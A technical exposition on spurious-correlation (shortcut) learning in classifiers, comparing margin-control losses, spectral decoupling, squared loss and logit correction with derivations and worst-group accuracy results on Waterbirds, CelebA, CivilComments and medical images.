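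With several classes, normalization could in principle expose some shortcut errors. A ten-class digit classifier that has learned both color and shape might see a digit in a misleading color and give the color's class a logit of 8, the shape's class 4 and the rest 0. On a faint digit that it classifies correctly, it might give the right class 4.2 and the rest 0. Softmax gives the error more confidence than the correct answer, 0.98 against 0.88. The normalized score with p = 2 reverses the order, 0.84 against 0.95, because the second large logit lowers the error's score. The network still gives the wrong answer, but a system that abstains when the score is low could now catch it.

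With two classes, the score no longer distinguishes one prediction from another. Subtracting the mean leaves g/2 and −g/2, and dividing by their p-norm gives a largest value of 2^(−1/p) for every image, whatever the gap g. ELogitNorm has the same problem during training. With two classes, D(z) is the size of the logit gap divided by ‖w_1 − w_2‖, so dividing the gap by D(z) always gives ±‖w_1 − w_2‖. Unless the code treats D(z) as a constant when it computes the gradient, the features receive no gradient, and only the length of the last layer's weights can change.

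## Whether penalizing large margins removes the shortcut

Puli and colleagues propose margin control, a family of losses that, unlike LogitNorm, keep the raw margin and penalize it once it exceeds a target. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on majority examples than on minority examples, so a loss that drives all margins towards the same value should reduce the weight on the shortcut.

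### Why equal margins can exclude the shortcut

In the four-point dataset, the margins a + Bb and a − Bb are equal only if b, the weight on the shortcut, is zero. The data model of Puli and colleagues also has noise coordinates, which a classifier could use to even out the margins one example at a time. Their second theorem rules this out when there are fewer weights than training examples (d < n). In that case, if a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin m, then with probability 1 its weight on the stable feature is m and all its other weights are zero.

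To see why, write w_e for the noise weights and e_i for the noise vector of example i multiplied by its label. The equal-margin conditions are

w_y + B·w_z + w_e·e_i = m for majority examples

w_y − B·w_z + w_e·e_i = m for minority examples

Subtracting one majority equation from another leaves w_e·(e_i − e_j) = 0, because the other terms cancel. The same is true within the minority group. If neither group is empty, this gives n − 2 equations for the d − 2 noise weights. Since the noise is random, with probability 1 enough of these equations are independent to make every noise weight zero. The original conditions then reduce to w_y + B·w_z = m and w_y − B·w_z = m, so w_z is zero and w_y is m.

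This argument fails for the max-margin classifier because its conditions are inequalities. Margins may exceed 1 by different amounts, so subtracting one condition from another does not constrain the noise weights.

### Four losses with a target margin

A loss that falls until the margin reaches a target and then rises has its lowest average when every margin equals the target. In this data model, a linear classifier that uses only the stable feature can give every example that margin, and no other linear classifier can when there are fewer weights than examples. Puli and colleagues designed three such losses and noticed that spectral decoupling, the logit penalty from the theory of gradient starvation, is a fourth. Below, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the user chooses T, u and λ.

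| Loss | Value for an example with margin m | Target margin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | log(1 + exp(−m(1 − σ(m/T)))) | 1.278T | 1.28 for T = 1 |
| σ-stitch | log(1 + exp(−m)) up to u, then log(1 + exp(m − 2u)) | u | 1 for u = 1 |
| marg-log | log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ log(1 + m²) | where 2λm/(1 + m²) = 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 2.65 for λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm² | where 2λm = 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 1.18 for λ = 0.1 |

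σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, so the product rises to a peak and then falls. (The paper gives the target as 0.278T, but that is the height of the peak. The margin at which it occurs is 1.278T, and the version in the paper's appendix uses that constant.) σ-stitch follows the ordinary loss up to u and its mirror image beyond that. The other two add a penalty on the size of the output.

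The losses differ most for margins far above the target. The spectral decoupling penalty grows with the square of the margin, so a few very large margins can dominate the gradient. Under σ-damp, the loss levels off at log 2, leaving almost no gradient to reduce a margin far above the target.

All four also limit confidence. At a margin of 1.18 the confidence is 0.76, so a network trained this way with λ = 0.1 stays far from saturation on typical training examples. The limit applies to the same logits the network uses at test time, unlike with LogitNorm.

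On the 300-dimensional linear task, margin control reached a test accuracy at or near 100% within 5,000 epochs, while ordinary training was still no better than chance after 50,000. The task has 1,000 examples, so the theorem applies.

### More weights than examples

When there are more noise dimensions than examples, the n − 2 equations no longer determine the noise weights, and a classifier that puts zero weight on the stable feature can still have equal margins. A shortcut weight of 1/B contributes 1 to every majority margin and −1 to every minority margin. If the noise vectors are linearly independent, some choice of noise weights adds 0 to each majority margin and 2 to each minority margin, which makes every margin 1.

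Training ends at one of these many solutions. For a linear model, the gradient of any of the four losses is a combination of the training inputs, so if gradient flow starts from zero and reaches equal margins, it does so with the shortest weight vector that produces them. Weight decay also favours short vectors. Puli and colleagues take their image and text experiments, which used overparameterized networks with weight decay, as evidence that choosing a solution this way works well.

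In their linear data model, however, the shortest equal-margin classifier can rely almost entirely on the shortcut. Let a be the stable feature's contribution to each margin, and c the shortcut's contribution to a majority margin (so −c to a minority margin). For margins of 1, the noise must supply 1 − a − c on majority examples and 1 − a + c on minority examples. When d is much larger than n, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and have a squared length of about d, so supplying an amount r on one example adds about r²/d to the squared length of the weights. If B is large, the shortcut's own weight adds almost nothing. With a majority share p, the total squared length is about

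a² + (n/d) × [p(1 − a − c)² + (1 − p)(1 − a + c)²]

which is smallest at

a = 4p(1 − p) / (4p(1 − p) + d/n) and c = (2p − 1)(1 − a)

For 1,000 examples, 40,000 noise dimensions and a majority share of 90%, a is about 0.01 and c is about 0.79. This classifier has equal margins on all training examples but misclassifies nearly every new minority example. Equal margins therefore exclude the shortcut only when the model can't memorize the training examples, and large networks usually can memorize them.

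Penalizing large margins may work better in practice than this calculation suggests. Puli and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 3,000 examples with 100 input dimensions. With 200 hidden units, the network has more than 20,000 weights, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ordinary training drove the training loss below 10⁻¹⁰, but test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 epochs. All four margin-control losses reached 100% test accuracy. The noise may have been harder to exploit, even for a network with this many weights, because there were far fewer input dimensions than examples.

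### Results on images and comments

In their main experiments, Puli and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT for CivilComments. For comparison, they also ran two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight in the second round to examples that the first network misclassified. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses the first network to predict each example's shortcut value, then trains a second network to produce similar representations for examples with the same label, even when their predicted shortcut values differ.

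None of the methods used group labels in training. In one set of runs, group labels on the validation data guided the choice of settings and the stopping time. In the other, the choice depended on validation accuracy averaged over the classes, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, none | CivilComments, group labels | CivilComments, none |
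|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 60.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| marg-log | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

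Every margin-control loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy in every column. Margin control's advantage over JTT and CNC was clearest without group labels, where those two methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training. Margin control took no longer per epoch than ordinary training, while JTT took two to six times as long.

Each figure is a mean of only two runs. For ordinary training on CelebA with group labels, the standard deviation was 9.4 points, so the two runs were at least 13 points apart. The gains of 7 to 10 points in that column are therefore weak evidence. The Waterbirds gains are more convincing because their standard deviations were between 1.1 and 3.4 points.

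The losses in these runs also differed from the ones in the theory. In all three datasets, one class makes up more than 75% of the examples, so a single target margin for all examples could lead the network to always predict the common class. Puli and colleagues therefore used separate settings for each class. For spectral decoupling, the penalty became λ(f − γ)², with a different γ for each class. With λ = 0.1, setting γ to 3 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class gives target margins of 3.2 and 1.18. This encourages equal margins within each class but not between classes. Ordinary cross-entropy had no per-class settings, so some of the improvement may come from compensating for class imbalance.

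Label errors limit what any of the methods can achieve on CelebA. A model trained with σ-damp on about 5,000 CelebA images with equal group sizes, and therefore no shortcut, still reached only 89% worst-group accuracy. Many of the images it got wrong showed blond people labelled "not blond".

### Learning rate and weight decay

The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both control margins implicitly, by making training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. Their best ordinary run used a large learning rate and peaked after 13 epochs, when the loss was about 0.4 in the majority group, in the minority group and overall. If all margins were equal, a loss of 0.4 would correspond to a margin of about 0.7. A run with a smaller learning rate had a clearly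 higher loss in the minority group, and its worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower.

This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, since the settings affect much more than the margins. Weight decay on its own also limits margins, but it doesn't equalize them. In the four-point dataset, the minimum with weight decay had a stable weight of 5.16 and a shortcut weight of 1.23. Spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1 would give a stable weight of 1.18 and a shortcut weight of zero.

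Margin control was less sensitive than ordinary training to learning rate and weight decay. On CelebA, ordinary training exceeded 60% with only two of the eight combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. The comparison somewhat favours margin control, because its result for each combination is the best of several versions, chosen using group labels.

### Spectral decoupling on colored digits

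*Gradient Starvation* arrives at equal margins by another route. The equation for α_i, the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example i, contains a matrix that couples the examples. Replacing weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)f² on the output removes this matrix:

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

Each α_i now evolves independently and ends at the same value, so every training example has the same margin. The cancellation requires a network with enough parameters to set its output on each training example separately. Equal margins are always possible for such a network, and many classifiers can have them.

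The experiments suggest that spectral decoupling reduces reliance on the shortcut, but they don't show that it removes it. In one test, models had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with color agreeing with the label on 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test set, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and training on gray images 73.0%. The settings were tuned on test data, so the spectral decoupling result shows what the method can do with the right settings, not how it would do in ordinary use.

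Pezeshki and colleagues then showed the trained networks colored images with no digit on them. Both the ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling were right on 9.4% of these images, so both had learned to use color. But the ordinary network's confidence was close to 100%, while the other network's was much lower. With spectral decoupling, a digit's shape could therefore outweigh its color, and accuracy on images with digits was 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary network. The penalty weakened the shortcut relative to the stable feature but did not remove it.

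Equal margins can't fully explain this result. Training accuracy with spectral decoupling was 70%, so about 30% of training examples had negative margins. The network had apparently not fitted the random labels, whereas ordinary training partly fitted them by using color.

On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version had four hyperparameters, two for each class. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy.

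### Tests in medical imaging

Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, compared spectral decoupling with weight decay on microscope images of prostate tissue. They created a shortcut by adding small squares to 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, only the cancerous images had squares. Accuracy was 75.2% with weight decay and 83.7% with spectral decoupling. Networks trained with squares on every image, and therefore without a shortcut, reached 87.5%.

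The improvement required the four-setting version, tuned on the test set, and small changes to the settings reduced it considerably. The version with a single λ gave no improvement.

Without an artificial shortcut, a single λ did help. The advantage of spectral decoupling grew from 0.35 percentage points on images like those in training to 9.5 points on images from another hospital. Much of that difference came from how the hospitals stain tissue. Adjusting the colors to match the training images raised the accuracy of the weight-decay networks by 7.5 points. Staining that varies between hospitals needn't be a shortcut, because it may be unrelated to the diagnosis within the training hospital.

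A third test did include a realistic shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first on images from similar sources, then on a much larger set in which most of the healthy patients came from a single hospital. A network could do well on the larger set by recognizing the hospital. With the larger set, the chance of ranking a COVID-19 patient above a healthy one in outside data fell by 6.5 percentage points for one method and 6.7 for the other. The paper is inconsistent about which method scored higher, but the two drops are nearly equal. Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that spectral decoupling did not remove this shortcut.

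### When the stable feature varies

In the data model of Puli and colleagues, the stable feature has exactly the same size in every example. The two-point example with the hidden bird shows how much depends on this. The training examples are (0.2, 1) and (1, −1), and equal margins of 1 require

0.2a + b = 1 and a − b = 1

The only solution is (5/3, 2/3), which is also the max-margin solution. The theorem's condition on the number of weights is nearly met here (two weights and two examples), but the stable feature alone can't give both photographs the same margin. Under spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1, the weights stop growing at 1.18 times (5/3, 2/3). The new photograph (0.2, −1) has a margin of −0.39, so the classifier still mislabels it, with confidence 0.60. Under ordinary training, that confidence approaches 1.

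Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, turn variation of this kind into a general objection. They study linear networks on data that form clusters with normally distributed spread, where examples with the shortcut belong to the largest clusters. Suppose that the cluster means are orthogonal. Let cluster k contain a share π_k of the data and have a mean of length r_k, and let s² be the average variance of the clusters. The minimum of the squared loss then puts a weight of size

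π_k r_k / (s² + π_k r_k²)

on the direction of cluster k. Without any spread, this is 1/r_k whatever the cluster's size. With means of length 1 and s² = 0.04, however, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.96 and one with 1% gets 0.2. Weight in any direction adds noise to the output on all examples, but weight in the direction of a small cluster improves the fit on only a few of them.

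Squared loss is relevant because it is itself a form of margin control. For labels of ±1, (f − y)² equals (1 − m)², which falls until the margin reaches 1 and rises beyond that. Corollary 3.3 by Lim and colleagues makes the link to spectral decoupling exact: as λ goes to infinity, the ratios between the weights approach those under squared loss. A strong penalty keeps all outputs close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, log 2 − m/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² and completing the square gives

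(λ/2)(m − 1/(2λ))² + a constant

This is squared loss with a target of 1/(2λ) instead of 1. Changing the target rescales all the weights but does not move the decision boundary.

The limit is also relevant at ordinary settings. The slope of squared loss rises linearly with the margin. With λ = 0.1 in Puli and colleagues' formula for spectral decoupling, the slope is −0.50 at a margin of 0, −0.28 at 0.5, zero at 1.18 and 0.28 at 2, so it is already nearly linear.

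Lim and colleagues illustrated the corollary by training a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in a plane, with the shortcut along the horizontal axis. Adding the penalty moved the boundary under cross-entropy but not under squared loss. With λ = 1, the cross-entropy boundary matched the squared-loss one. In a related test, changing the sizes of the clusters moved the boundary only when the clusters had a substantial spread.

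### Reconciling the two results

The corollary is consistent with the uniform-margin theorem because the two apply to different settings. On the theorem's data, using the stable feature alone also minimizes squared loss. But when the clusters are noisy and there are fewer weights than examples, no linear classifier can give every example the same margin. Minimizing the loss then means trading off the spread of margins within each group against the gap between the groups, and using the shortcut can reduce the total loss.

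A small change to the four-point dataset shows the trade-off. Let the stable feature vary around 1 with variance v, and let the shortcut be strong enough that its own noise doesn't matter. With a and c as before, the average squared loss is

v·a² + p(1 − a − c)² + (1 − p)(1 − a + c)²

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expression for the shortest equal-margin classifier with d/n replaced by v, so the same replacement gives the solution. When v is zero, a is 1 and c is zero, as in the theorem.

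When the majority share is 99% and the standard deviation is 0.2 (v = 0.04), the stable feature alone would misclassify fewer than one example in a million. Squared loss gives a = 0.497 and c = 0.492, so the two contributions nearly cancel on minority examples, and about 48% of those examples are misclassified.

Ordinary cross-entropy would do much better here if it had unlimited data. The logit gap that minimizes its loss is 2/v = 50 times the stable feature, plus or minus log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 depending on the shortcut. With this gap, the model misclassifies about three minority examples in a million. A very large weight on a precise stable feature protects the minority group in this example, and limiting the margins removes that protection. With a finite training set the comparison could turn out differently, because ordinary training would then move toward the max-margin direction.

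Real networks can compute nonlinear functions of a noisy feature, so a deep network could in principle map many different pictures of a bird to the same output and reach equal margins with the stable feature alone. But a network that flexible can also memorize its training examples, and then equal margins no longer determine which features it uses.

Lim and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-18 and found that spectral decoupling did not improve accuracy on either dataset. Accuracy was about 82% on Waterbirds and 95.1% on CelebA under cross-entropy, squared loss and spectral decoupling. They also compared the predictions with "shortcut labels", which for Waterbirds count a bird as a waterbird only if it is over water. The predictions matched these labels slightly more often, at about 83% and 95.3%. That small difference is weak evidence, and less useful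 than the accuracy result, because they chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the network predicted for most images in each group. Puli and colleagues also set λ to 0.1, but they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and a separate γ for each class, while Lim and colleagues used one learning rate and one weight decay. This may explain why the two teams' results disagree.

Pretraining can matter more than the loss. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy to tell cats from dogs when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The network relied on fur color when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal itself when it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains both cats and dogs.

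### Losses with heavier tails

A loss whose slope decays more slowly than an exponential could also avoid margin maximization. Puli and colleagues mention losses such as 1/(1 + m^K), which don't lead to the max-margin classifier, but leave open whether these losses also favour shortcuts.

In the four-point dataset, a loss that behaves like 1/m at large margins does worse than cross-entropy. Gradient flow makes both margins grow like the cube root of time, and the ratio of the majority margin to the minority margin approaches the cube root of p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 this ratio is 2.67, so the shortcut's weight settles at 45% of the stable feature's weight (with B = 1), whereas under the exponential loss that percentage slowly falls to zero. The shortcut persists under the 1/m loss because majority examples keep a share of the gradient however well the classifier fits them, so their greater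 number continues to affect the weights.

### Shifting the logits by group

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, aim for unequal margins instead. During training they add log P(y, a) to the logit of each class y, where P(y, a) is the share of the training data with that class and the example's shortcut value a. For two classes the loss becomes

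log(1 + exp(−(m − s))), where s = log(P(other class, a) / P(true class, a))

An example from a rare combination has a positive s and needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With the Waterbirds group sizes, s is 4.1 for waterbirds on land, 1.7 for landbirds on water, −1.7 for waterbirds on water, and −4.1 for landbirds on land. The correction, which applies only in training, accounts for the part of the prediction that the background alone justifies, so learning that part lowers the loss less.

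In the four-point dataset with p = 0.95, the minority margin is 2.94 below the majority margin in the long run under ordinary training and 2.94 above it under logit correction. Liu and colleagues measured the same reversal in networks trained on Waterbirds and colored digits.

They argue that the correction reduces both statistical and geometric skew, but with long training it doesn't reduce geometric skew. At large margins m, the loss is close to exp(s) × exp(−m), so the shift s only multiplies the example's weight, by about 62 for waterbirds on land. Like any reweighting of separable data, this leaves the max-margin direction unchanged. Any effect on geometric skew must come before the model's weights approach that direction.

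The method doesn't need group labels for the training images. A second network trains alongside the first with a loss that gives less influence to examples the second network fits poorly, which makes it rely on the shortcut. Its predictions serve as guesses of each example's shortcut value. Liu and colleagues also blend minority images with majority images of the same class. Each blend is a new example that adds its own margin condition, so the blends can change the max-margin direction.

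Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, close to the 91.4% and 88.9% of group DRO. These figures are higher than those for margin control, but the experiments differed in their settings and baselines (ordinary training scored 62.9% and 46.9% here), so they can't be used to rank the two approaches. On a dataset of faces with age as the label and gender as the shortcut, ordinary training classified 56.9% of the minority group correctly. Blending alone raised this to 63.2%, logit correction alone to 66.5%, and the two together to 69.7%.
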